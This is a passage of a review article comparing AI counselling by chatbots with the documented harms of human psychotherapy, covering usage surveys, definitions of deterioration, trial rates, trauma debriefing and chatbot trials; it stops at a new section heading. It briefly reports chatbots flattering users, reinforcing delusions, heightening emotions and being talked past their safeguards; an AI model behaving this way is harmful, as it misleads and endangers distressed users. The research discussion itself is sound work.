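# AI counselling at population scale and the known harms of psychotherapy

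## Psychotherapy, AI counselling and the kinds of harm

AI counselling is the use of a conversational AI for emotional support or personal advice. It includes both using a product sold as therapy and asking a general-purpose assistant about one's marriage. Psychotherapy, which AI counselling partly imitates, works on average, but clinicians have long known that some clients get worse during therapy, some come to depend on the therapist, and some take on the therapist's values or even false beliefs. It is not yet known whether these harms grow, shrink or change when a single AI system counsels millions of people, and research on human therapy is the best place to start investigating this.

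### Therapists and chatbots

Countries disagree about what psychotherapy is. Austria recognises 23 approaches to it and Sweden only a few. In *How to Define Psychological Therapy and Psychotherapy?*, Rief, Asbrand and colleagues (2026), a German group of clinicians, researchers and people who had been in therapy, propose a four-part definition that isn't tied to any school of therapy. Under this definition, psychotherapy uses evidence-based psychological procedures rather than drugs or surgery. The procedures rest on scientifically sound assumptions about how the mind works and changes. Their purpose is to diagnose, prevent or treat clinically relevant conditions, which can include insomnia and chronic pain as well as depression. The provider is a person with specific training. Counselling is a looser term, usually for shorter help with ordinary trouble such as a bereavement or a divorce,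 often without a diagnosis. The two overlap a good deal in practice.

The fourth part of the definition excludes chatbots, unless a human therapist guides the process in which the client uses them. In countries with a psychotherapy act, the definition determines who may treat patients and what the health system pays for. It doesn't show whether chatbots help or harm the people who use them.

A chatbot is a program that imitates human conversation. The review *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* distinguishes the original rule-based chatbots, which follow a decision tree, from later ones that retrieve a suitable reply or use AI to produce one. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, an early rule-based program, played a psychotherapist by picking key words out of what the user typed and turning them into open questions. Some people found it comforting. Diel, Torous and colleagues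 (2026) recall in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that Weizenbaum argued against treating mental disorders this way.

Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a statistical model trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Further training makes its output read like the replies of a helpful assistant. Unlike a rule-based program, which can output only what its designers put into it, an LLM will produce a fluent answer to nearly anything, including situations its designers never considered.

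Some developers build chatbots specifically for mental health. Kai, for example, had input from licensed therapists and psychologists and helps connect users with professional care, according to The Jerusalem Post. A trial with almost 1,000 distressed Israeli students compared it with in-person group therapy and with a waiting list. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude are not designed for a particular group of patients, and US medical privacy rules do not automatically cover what users tell them. In polling for Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of those who had sought such support from chatbots reported using general-purpose ones, and 29% reported using specialised ones such as Wysa or Woebot. Trials of products like Kai therefore cover the less widely used kind of AI counselling.

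### How many people use it

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval, surveyed 584 adults who already used generative AI. Of these, 29.3% had used it for emotional support or advice on coping, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026) reported the study in November 2026 under the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, which rounds the figure up slightly and refers to AI users, not all adults. Avi Blizovsky (2026) noted in the Hebrew-language science magazine *Hayadan* that the sample was Israeli and that a single occasion was enough to count as use. The more useful result may be that distress predicted use better than anything else the study measured. People who use AI counselling are more distressed to begin with, so we can learn little about a chatbot's effects from a finding that users feel worse than non-users.

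Companies' counts of conversations give another picture. On 29 November 2026 The New York Times published "A.I. Is His Wingman", an article by Kashmir Hill that drew on an internal OpenAI document an employee had given the paper. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reviewed 1.5 million interactions from December 2025 and found that about 6% of users sought personal guidance. Life advice is a broad category that includes help with polishing a dating profile, which a man in Hill's article gets from ChatGPT.

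Figures from other surveys range from 2.7% to 27%, but the surveys asked different questions of different groups. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 16% of American adults had asked AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Its sample was 1,343 people, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. An Elon University poll reported by Newsday asked more broadly about personal, emotional or social queries and found a share of 27%. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) reported that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8 million people, had ever sought mental health advice from AI, up from 13.1% a year earlier in a survey with slightly different wording. By contrast, Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, describes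 an English school survey of 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, in which only 2.7% had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year.

Part of the gap between the American and English teenagers is probably real, since the English students answered in early 2025 and the Americans in November 2025, but much of it comes from how the questions were worded. The American survey asked about advice when "feeling sad, angry, nervous, or stressed", at any time in the respondent's life. The English survey listed chatbots among places to get mental health support, and a teenager who had complained to ChatGPT about a friend might not tick that box. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, and offered 27% as their own approximation.

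Estimates of how often people discuss mental health with AI depend heavily on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90%, 23 times as many, contained some mental health content. Both percentages may be higher in private use, because these transcripts come from a public collection and people are less likely to confide in a chatbot when they know others may read the conversation.

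Perhaps a quarter of AI users have tried AI counselling at least once, but far fewer seem to use it regularly. In the American youth survey, about one respondent in twelve used a chatbot for mental health advice at least monthly.

### What counts as harm from treatment

Researchers on psychotherapy have several words for things going badly, and they have not always used them consistently. Rosendahl, Klatte and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing the negative effects of psychotherapy*, organise the vocabulary around one distinction, between the negative effects of a treatment that the therapist applied correctly and the reactions to incorrect treatment or malpractice. Part of the same team, Klatte, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, had earlier set out the individual terms. With small changes of name they are these:

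- An adverse event is any unwanted event during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it.
- A side effect is an unwanted effect of a treatment that the therapist gave correctly.
- A malpractice effect is harm from a treatment that the therapist gave wrongly or unethically.
- Deterioration is a worsening of symptoms larger than measurement error, whatever its cause.
- Non-response is the lack of any clinically meaningful improvement by the end of treatment, again whatever the cause.

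Ines, an invented client, sees a therapist about nightmares after a car crash. In the fourth session she describes the crash in detail for the first time. She goes home shaking and sleeps badly for three nights. Her score on a weekly questionnaire, where higher is worse, rises from 14 to 17. In this example, scores can vary by up to five points without any real change in the person.

Ines's bad nights are an adverse event. If the therapist was using a sound trauma method properly, they are also a side effect. If the therapist pushed her into the memory without preparation and then showed her out because the hour was up, they are a malpractice effect, although Ines may feel the same in both cases. She has not deteriorated, because a three-point change is within the measurement error. If she finishes treatment at 22, she will have deteriorated, even if the cause is her father's death in the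 spring. If she finishes at 14, she will be a non-responder.

The shaking in the session is harder to categorise. Klatte and colleagues count as adverse only those effects "which were not means of therapy", and going back over a frightening memory may be how the treatment works. Simply Psychology's *The Unspoken Risks of Psychotherapy* likewise describes distress over recalled memories as possibly a normal and temporary part of getting better. Counts of side effects therefore depend heavily on how much distress researchers classify as harm rather than as part of the treatment.

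If Ines describes the crash to a general-purpose chatbot instead, the bad nights that follow are still an unwanted event. But it makes little sense to ask whether they are a side effect or a malpractice effect, because nobody prescribed a treatment and no manual defines its correct application. The distinction that Rosendahl and colleagues treat as central will be hard to apply until a developer writes such a standard or a court or regulator imposes one. Deterioration and non-response still apply, since they require only a measurement before and another after, but in ordinary use no one takes these measurements. There may also be nobody else who would notice. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young Americans who had used chatbots for mental health advice had told no one.

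### Five groups of harm from chatbots

Diel and colleagues conducted a scoping review of how LLM chatbots might harm mental health. A scoping review maps what a field has written without grading the quality of each study. They kept 119 articles from 3,137 search results. From the 32 general conceptual articles among these, they extracted 22 types of harm and sorted them into five groups, with some harms in more than one. They did not compare the list with human therapy, but a rough comparison is possible using Klatte and colleagues' catalogue of possible adverse effects, which includes new symptoms, suicidal thoughts, stigma, strained relationships and dependence on the therapist.

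| Group in Diel and colleagues | Examples | Counterpart in human therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and psychological | Worsening of suicidal crises or delusions, emotional dependence, manipulation | Close |
| Behavioural and relational | Dependence with social withdrawal, simulated empathy, mistaking the chatbot for a therapist | Close for dependence, weak for the rest |
| Cognitive and educational | Loss of skills through handing over mental work | Weak |
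| Safety failures in the output | Invented facts, bias, sycophancy, harmful content | Similar errors, different causes |
| Governance, privacy and structural | Data leaks, targeted marketing, sudden shutdown, missing regulation | Partial |

Human therapists also get facts wrong, hold prejudices and tell clients what they want to hear, so the harms in the fourth group are more familiar than their technical names suggest. Some of the causes are new, however. A chatbot can flatter users because of flaws in its training data, and users can sometimes bypass its safeguards with a cleverly worded request, which would not work on a therapist's scruples. In the fifth group, a leak of chat logs is a familiar breach of confidentiality, but therapists do not use what clients tell them to sell advertising. Sudden shutdown is partly new. Clients also lose therapists who retire or die, but this affects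 one caseload at a time, whereas a company that closes a service cuts off all its users on the same day.

The 22 types of harm do not include the client's gradual adoption of the counsellor's values, which has long worried writers on psychotherapy. Manipulation and bias are the closest types, but a counsellor can shift a client's values without deception or prejudice. The omission may only reflect who writes in this literature and what they look for.

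The list records concerns more than findings. All 32 articles behind it are conceptual, meaning they argue from theory, earlier literature or reported cases and collect no data. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", the proposed link between chatbot use and delusions, are also conceptual, as are two of the 36 on dependence. In total, 40 of the 119 articles, or a third, are conceptual. Of the 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested the chatbot with invented prompts and graded the replies, so they involved no actual users. Data security came up in 13 of the conceptual articles and invented facts in 12, but these counts measure how often authors raised a concern, not how often anyone came to harm.

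Diel and colleagues report finding no research on whether inappropriate replies change users' mental health. They judged the evidence strongest for cognitive overreliance, where experiments show that people perform worse after delegating tasks to a chatbot, but this group of harms has the least to do with counselling. They searched only for harms, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

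### More people, fewer counsellors

Scale changes AI counselling in two separate ways. The first is reach. People who would never have seen a therapist, because of cost, shame, waiting lists or because their trouble seemed too small, can now get a reply in seconds. In the American youth survey, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. That is close to the 19.8% who, by a separate estimate, receive professional counselling, though typing a few questions is very different from a course of counselling. Of the 184 chatbot users in that sample, 130 had not spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months. In the English survey, 92.1% of chatbot users had also found other support, but that figure includes friends and family. Only 46.1% had used formal health or social care, so more than half were outside professional care there too. Some of the people reached are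 in serious trouble. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress, though no outsider has verified this figure.

The other effect, which does not depend on reach, is that one counsellor replaces many. If every existing therapy client moved to the same chatbot, no new person would get help, but one model would have replaced thousands of therapists with different training, temperaments and blind spots. According to the OpenAI document, the company's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that it could heighten a user's emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give firm answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?" Many human counsellors have these habits too, but each sees only a few dozen clients at a time, and a dissatisfied client can try another counsellor. ChatGPT's habits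 can appear in any conversation where someone asks it about a relationship, as can any correction OpenAI makes.

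## Getting worse in psychotherapy: how often, and how often because of it

Any figure for how often chatbots make people worse should be compared with the figure for human therapists. In trials of therapy for depression, about one client in twenty finishes measurably worse than they started. People in the same trials who get no therapy deteriorate more often, so therapy must prevent more deterioration than it causes. It may still cause some, but trials of this kind cannot show how much.

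### How much worse counts as worse

To decide whether a client's score has worsened by more than measurement error, most researchers use the reliable change index (RCI), which Jacobson and Truax set out in 1991. It divides the change in a client's score by the typical size of the change that measurement error alone produces:

RCI = (after − before) / S_diff

S_diff = √2 · s · √(1 − r)

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores differ between people, and r is the reliability of the questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 1. A reliability of 0.87 means that 87% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the other 13% is error. The typical error in a single score is s · √(1 − r). A change is the difference between two scores whose errors are independent and the same size, so its typical error is √2 times that of a single score.

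On a questionnaire with s = 6 and r = 0.87, the typical error in one score is about 2.2 points, and S_diff is about 3.1. If errors follow a bell curve, error alone will push the index above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers use 1.96 as the cut-off. On this questionnaire, that means a change of about 6 points. Suppose Ines, the client with nightmares after a car crash, fills it in each week. Her rise from 14 to 17 gives an index of about 1, which is too small to count, but a rise to 22 would count, with an index of 2.6. The threshold on real questionnaires is often a little higher. *Does Internet-based guided self-help for depression cause harm?*, an analysis of 18 trials, used 7.68 points on one common depression scale and 7.63 on another.

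Up to 2.5% of clients whose true state is unchanged will cross the threshold for deterioration through error alone. The index also misses some clients who have truly worsened. On Ines's questionnaire, a client who has truly worsened by 6 points has an even chance of crossing the threshold, and one who has worsened by 3 points has about a one in six chance.

The threshold also depends on the reliability that researchers assume. With r = 0.75 instead of 0.87, the threshold increases from 6 points to just over 8, so Ines's eight-point rise no longer meets it.

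### Deterioration rates in trials

Pim Cuijpers, a Dutch clinical psychologist, has led much of the work on deterioration in therapy for depression. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 randomised trials containing 23 comparisons between therapy and a control group. The risk of deterioration in therapy was 0.39 times the risk in the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57). The median rate in the therapy groups was 4%, but some trials had rates above 10%. The researchers could not pool the absolute rates because the trials defined deterioration differently. In Metapsy's *Can psychotherapy have negative effects?*, written for patients, Cuijpers gives a later estimate of about 5% in therapy and 13% in control groups over the same period.

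The rates for young people are similar. Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, analysed 40 trials with 3,779 participants and estimated that 6% deteriorated in therapy and 13% in control groups. On these figures, therapists would have to treat about 13 young people to prevent one deterioration. (The abstract gives 5.1, which does not fit the rates beside it.)

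The team estimated how many clients got worse from the average and spread of scores in each group, rather than counting individual cases. They assumed a bell curve and calculated what share of it lay beyond the threshold. This makes the comparison less informative than it looks, because when therapy lowers the average score, the whole curve shifts and less of it lies beyond the threshold, even if the therapy harmed a few individuals. Harm to a minority would show up only as a wider curve.

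McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, objected to Cuijpers and colleagues' description of the 6% as "clinically significant deterioration". The index identifies only people whose change is unlikely to be pure measurement error, and it left 40% of the therapy group unclassified. McAleavey used the published percentages to estimate the distribution of observed changes, then removed the part of its spread due to measurement error. In units of S_diff, the therapy group improved by 2.23 on average, and removing the error reduced the spread from 2.70 to 2.50. By this estimate, about 19% of the therapy group got worse by any amount, compared with 36% of the control groups.

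McAleavey is right that 6% is the share of people who worsened past a cautious threshold, not the share who got worse at all. But 19% is a poor estimate of serious deterioration, since it includes young people whose depression deepened by an amount nobody would notice. It also depends on the same bell curve as the original figures. In both calculations, the rate of worsening in therapy is about half the rate without it.

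Trials of therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have found low rates of harm, even though clients often have to go back over the event in detail. Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina (2022), in *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder*, reviewed 56 trials with 4,230 patients and found rates between 0 and 5% for the various kinds of harm. Patients in therapy had 0.21 times the risk of deterioration of passive controls, such as people on a waiting list, and 0.36 times that of active controls, such as people receiving usual care. They also describe an earlier review of four trials of prolonged exposure, a treatment built around repeated retelling of the trauma. Nobody in those treatment groups deteriorated to a clinically significant degree, while 8.1% of people on the waiting lists did. Symptoms often flare up early in this sort of treatment, but the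 flare-ups do not seem to predict a worse result.

A 2026 review led by Hoppen extends this work to children and adolescents, with 71 studies and more than 5,600 participants. According to the University of Münster's press release, *Negative side effects of psychological treatments are rare*, "less than 0.01%" of the young people deteriorated and 0.29% had an adverse event. The first figure cannot be a simple count, because 0.01% of 5,600 is less than one person. It may be a proportion of 0.01, or 1%, that the press release mislabelled as a percentage, or it may be the output of a statistical model. Harms were not significantly more frequent in therapy than in control groups, a finding that does not depend on this figure.

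All these rates come from the minority of trials that reported on harm. Only 6% of the trials that compared therapy for adult depression with a control condition reported deterioration rates. Cobbaert, Elwyn and colleagues' essay *When psychiatry does not learn* (2026) cites a review by Jonsson and colleagues of 132 randomised trials of psychological treatments. The review found no sign of harm monitoring in 79% of the trials, and only 3% described both the adverse events and the method of collecting them. More recent trials are not obviously better. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a 2026 review, found information relevant to adverse effects in 10 of 40 studies.

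It is hard to know which way this gap biases the published rates. Researchers who look for harm may run more careful trials, with better therapists and closer supervision, in which case the rates in ordinary practice would be higher. Some researchers may also have found harm and left it out of their papers. But teams that saw nothing alarming may not have mentioned harm at all, which would make the published rates too high.

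### What clients report

Surveys can measure how many clients in ordinary services believe therapy harmed them. The largest, *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2016), covered people using 184 services in England and Wales. Of 14,587 respondents, 763 (5.2%) reported lasting bad effects from the treatment. Jarrett (2016), in *How often does psychotherapy make people feel worse?*, explains that this figure includes people who agreed only slightly that they had experienced such effects, and that some respondents were still in therapy, which seems early to call an effect lasting. No type of therapy stood out as worse than the others. People from ethnic and sexual minorities reported bad effects more often, as did those who felt they had received too little information beforehand.

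McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues (2021), in *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions*, put the same statement to people who had finished treatment in English secondary care, which takes more severe and complicated cases, and 14.1% agreed. The questionnaire specifies "lasting" effects because patients in earlier interviews had described feeling unsettled during therapy and then working through it. Only 14.8% of the people sent the survey answered, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Respondents who felt they had not had the right number of sessions had about three times the odds of agreeing or giving a neutral answer. Some of them may have been complaining more about too little therapy than about harm from the therapy they got.

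The numbers are far higher when the question is broader. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, screened a representative sample of 5,562 Germans and interviewed 244 who had been in therapy within the past six years. Interviewers read out 20 possible negative effects and asked whether each had happened, how much of a burden it had been, and whether the treatment had caused it. Of the 244, 83.2% had experienced at least one effect and 56.6% blamed at least one on the therapy. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories. 57.8% reported this, and about two-thirds of them attributed it to treatment. As with Ines's shaking in the session, this may have been part of how the treatment worked.

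Other answers are harder to excuse that way. In the German sample, 16.8% had felt violated by something the therapist said, and 6.5% felt the therapist had forced them to do things they did not want to do. One person reported a sexual assault. Yet 67.7% said therapy had improved their depressed mood, and most described a good relationship with the therapist, so therapy evidently both helped and hurt many people.

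Vybíral and colleagues (2023), in *Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients' perspective*, gathered 936 statements about such complaints from 51 interview studies. In 29 of the studies, clients described a therapist who had devalued them, for instance by dismissing the problem they came with. In 19, clients felt misunderstood even though the therapist seemed attentive. One Arab client thought the therapist had learned about Muslim men from television. Some of these experiences are malpractice effects and others come from ordinary clumsiness, but a symptom score might not register any of them.

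The rate of deterioration in trials of therapy for depression and the rate of lasting bad effects in the survey by Crawford and colleagues are both about 5%, but the match is probably a coincidence. The trials count everyone whose scores got worse, while the survey counts everyone who blames the therapy for lasting bad effects. *Deterioration in mental health* (Låver, McAleavey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on clients who found therapy helpful even though their scores deteriorated, in some cases perhaps because they had become more aware of their difficulties. The 15 patients interviewed for the paper, in Norway, described hiding their symptoms from others and from themselves as part of getting worse, and people who do that may well hide them on a questionnaire too.

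### How many clients does therapy make worse?

On the Metapsy site, Cuijpers uses the rates of 5% and 13% to reassure patients that therapy prevents deterioration in some clients, and that those who deteriorate despite it would probably have done so anyway. The rates support the first claim but are only compatible with the second.

If we could see how each of 100 clients would fare both with and without therapy, we could sort them into four groups. Some would get worse either way. Some would get worse only without therapy, so therapy rescues them. Some would get worse only with therapy, so therapy harms them. The rest would not get worse in either case. The table gives three ways of dividing the 100 among these groups.

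| If therapy harms | Worse either way | Worse only without therapy | Worse only with therapy | Worse in neither case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 8 | 0 | 87 |
| 2 clients | 3 | 10 | 2 | 85 |
| 5 clients | 0 | 13 | 5 | 82 |

In every row, 5 people get worse if all 100 have therapy, and 13 get worse if none do. A trial measures only these two totals, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without therapy, so all three rows would produce the same trial result. The share of clients whom therapy makes worse is somewhere from 0 to 5%. It can't be above 5%, because only 5 of the 100 get worse in therapy, and it could be 0, because all 5 might be among the 13 who would have got worse anyway.

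Neither end of the range is very plausible. At 0%, no client in any of these trials would have deteriorated because of a careless remark or a badly chosen method. At 5%, therapy would have helped everyone who would have got worse without it, and harmed 5 clients in every 100 who would otherwise not have deteriorated. If the risks of getting worse with and without therapy were unrelated, fewer than 1 client in 100 would deteriorate either way and more than 4 would be harmed. The two risks are probably related, because someone with severe problems and little support is more likely to do badly in both situations. That lowers the number harmed, but we can't tell from the trials by how much.

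The 5% ceiling applies only to people who cross the threshold. It leaves out a client whose score rises by four points because of therapy, and one who would have recovered by the spring but stays the same because the therapist keeps returning to a subject the client was ready to drop. But some of the 5% may not be worse at all, since measurement error puts a few people over the threshold.

The 13% figure comes from control groups, and being in a control group is not the same as ordinary life without therapy. People on a waiting list may put off seeking other help or trying to get better because treatment is coming. In the trials with young people, those in therapy were 2.21 times as likely as those on a waiting list to see their symptoms halve, but only 1.34 times as likely as those receiving usual care. If the real rate of deterioration without therapy is lower than 13%, therapy prevents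 deterioration in fewer people than the trials suggest. The range for the share of people it harms would stay at 0 to 5% unless the rate without therapy fell below 5%.

According to Vybíral and colleagues, the American psychologist Allen Bergin observed in 1966 that outcomes varied more among treated people than among untreated ones, and suggested that therapy made some people better and others worse. McAleavey's reconstruction fits that observation, with a spread in outcomes of 2.50 in therapy and 2.24 in the control groups. But the spread would also widen if therapy helped everyone and helped some much more than others. Therapists also differ in how often their clients deteriorate. This too suggests that therapy makes some people worse, but the differences could also arise if all therapists helped their clients and some helped much more than others.

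Comparing group rates can prove that a treatment makes people worse only if the treated group does worse than the untreated group. In most kinds of psychotherapy the treated group does not do worse, but it has in one brief, well-meant intervention that consisted only of talk.

### Debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s and 1990s it was common to offer people a single session of counselling within days of an accident, an assault or a disaster. In this session, known as psychological debriefing, the counsellor took the person through what had happened and what they had thought and felt, and explained which reactions were normal. Talking early was intended to prevent PTSD.

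Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, tested debriefing on 133 adults with burns, some of whom had the session with a partner. Interviewers who did not know who had been debriefed followed up 110 of the participants at 3 and 13 months. At 13 months, 26% of the debriefed group had PTSD, against 9% of the control group. By chance, the debriefed group had worse burns and higher distress to begin with, which probably explains part of the difference.

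*Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reports a three-year follow-up of a trial in which some people injured in road accidents received a debriefing session soon afterwards and others did not. After three years, the debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more anxiety about travelling as a passenger. The session seems to have done the most harm to people who were the most distressed at the start, with intrusive memories and efforts to avoid reminders. Those in this group who were not debriefed recovered, while those who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later.

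Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tried to find out which part of the session was responsible. They randomised 236 survivors to a session on their emotions, a session of information about trauma, or no session. On average, the three groups improved equally over six months. But among people who were very jumpy and on edge at the start, those in the emotional session had more PTSD symptoms at six weeks than those who had no session. This finding comes from one subgroup at one time point, so it is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the result from the road accidents.

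Most other trials found that debriefing made no difference. In *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 trials, found no evidence that a single session prevented PTSD, and recommended ending compulsory debriefing. Defenders of the method replied that it had been designed for groups of emergency workers, as part of a longer programme of support, and that the trials had mostly tested it on injured individuals in hospital. This is a fair objection to applying the results to fire crews, but it does not defend the version the trials tested, which many services were offering to the public at the time.

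The harm from debriefing cannot come simply from talking about a traumatic event. Trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy also asks people to go over what happened, and Hoppen and colleagues found that it carried about half the risk of serious adverse events that other psychological treatments did. But that therapy treats people who already have PTSD, and it runs over many sessions, which lets the therapist see how the client is coping from week to week. Counsellors gave debriefing to nearly everyone in the first days after an event, although most people would have recovered without help, and then left. It is still unclear which of these differences matters most.

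The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld put debriefing on a list of potentially harmful treatments in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007). A treatment qualified if it caused lasting psychological or physical harm to clients or others, such as their relatives, and if independent research teams had replicated the finding. A passing increase in symptoms during treatment did not count. For sudden and extreme harms, Lilienfeld also accepted repeated case reports, such as reports of children dying in therapies that used physical restraint. The list also includes techniques for recovering supposedly forgotten memories and "Scared Straight" programmes, in which prisoners try to frighten teenagers out of crime. These programmes increased offending in randomised trials.

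Lilienfeld offered the list as provisional, and at least one entry has held up badly. He included grief counselling for people with normal bereavement reactions partly because of a widely repeated claim that about 38% of such clients would have done better without it. Larson and Hoyt (2007), in *What Has Become of Grief Counseling?*, traced the claim to an unpublished dissertation. The dissertation used a statistic meant to show, from the scores of treated and untreated groups, how many individuals the treatment had made worse, but Larson and Hoyt found that the statistic had no sound basis.

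## Getting worse while using an AI counsellor

On average, people who use a therapy chatbot in a trial end up less depressed than people who do not, and nothing in these trials resembles the harm from debriefing. But the trials mostly test products built for mental health, sometimes with staff checking the replies, while most AI counselling happens on general-purpose chatbots in conversations that nobody monitors. Evidence on ordinary use comes from tests in which researchers grade models' replies to simulated users, and from the medical notes and chat logs of people who came to harm. There is strong evidence from these sources that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite clear evidence against them. Nobody yet knows how many people get worse because of a chatbot, since no study has compared enough users with similar non-users.

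### Trials of therapy chatbots

Therabot is an LLM chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Its developers trained it on example dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported the first randomised trial of such a system. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. The average user sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on the app.

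National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks, meaning the two groups differed by 0.84 standard deviations, and 0.79 at eight. For worries about weight, it was 0.82 and then 0.63. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a 51% reduction in depression symptoms among users, but by eight weeks people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as many points as users without any chatbot.

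These averages also allow a rough estimate of deterioration if we assume, as Cuijpers and colleagues did for human therapy, that results follow a bell curve. On this estimate, about 3% of the Therabot group and 10% of the waiting list got worse in the first four weeks by at least five points, the usual threshold for a meaningful change on this scale. The corresponding estimates for human therapy are similar, at 5% and 13%. Harm to a minority would widen the spread of results, but the standard deviations were almost identical, at 6.1 points with Therabot and 6.0 on the waiting list. A trial of this size could still miss harm to a small group of people.

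Staff also reviewed all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them, a safeguard that ordinary users lack. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Thirteen is very few among tens of thousands of messages, but at the same rate per person, a million users would receive more than 120,000 inappropriate replies over a trial of the same length. No company employs enough staff to follow up on them all by phone. Heinz concluded that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

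The trial had other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, they had volunteered after seeing an advertisement, and about 27% were already receiving other treatment. As with human therapy, comparing the treatment with a waiting list probably makes it look better than comparing it with usual care would.

Later results are more modest. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. Depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire-only group, with no significant difference between the two chatbots. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. This is one of the few randomised tests of the kind of chatbot most people use. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*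 (Yesil, 2026) reports that, in another trial, a year's access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

Pooled results also favour chatbots for depression. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, covers 27 trials with 4,247 participants and reports an effect size of 0.55, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. It estimates that the result of a new trial would probably fall between a very large benefit and a slight worsening. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from November 2026, reports an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and practically no effect on anxiety across eight.

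Deterioration rates are harder to find. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) covers mental health apps of every kind, and only 55 of its 171 trials reported adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% deteriorated. The odds of deterioration were 0.79 times those in the control groups, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.01, so the apps may have prevented a little deterioration or none. In human therapy for depression, the risk was 0.39 times that of the controls. The populations differ, but therapists seem to prevent more deterioration than apps do. The review includes only trials found in a May 2024 search, ten months before the Therabot results came out, so it provides little evidence about chatbots built on LLMs.

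Most studies of LLM chatbots are too small to measure deterioration. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* lists 36 studies in which people used such systems for support. The median study had 42 participants, 26 of the 36 had no control group, and 35 recruited people without a diagnosed disorder. If 5% of people deteriorate, a study of 42 people will include about two who do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot had raised the rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, four times as many as in the Therabot trial.

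Companies have far more users than that, but their studies often lack a comparison group. Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed real users of a therapy chatbot called Ash through their first four weeks. They note that earlier evaluations rarely looked for harms such as an inflated view of oneself, which are sensible to check for in people who talk every day to an encouraging machine. Van Swearingen and Hull both have posts at Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The study had no comparison group of similar people who did not use Ash, so any change over the four weeks, good or bad, might have happened anyway.

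### What models write to simulated users

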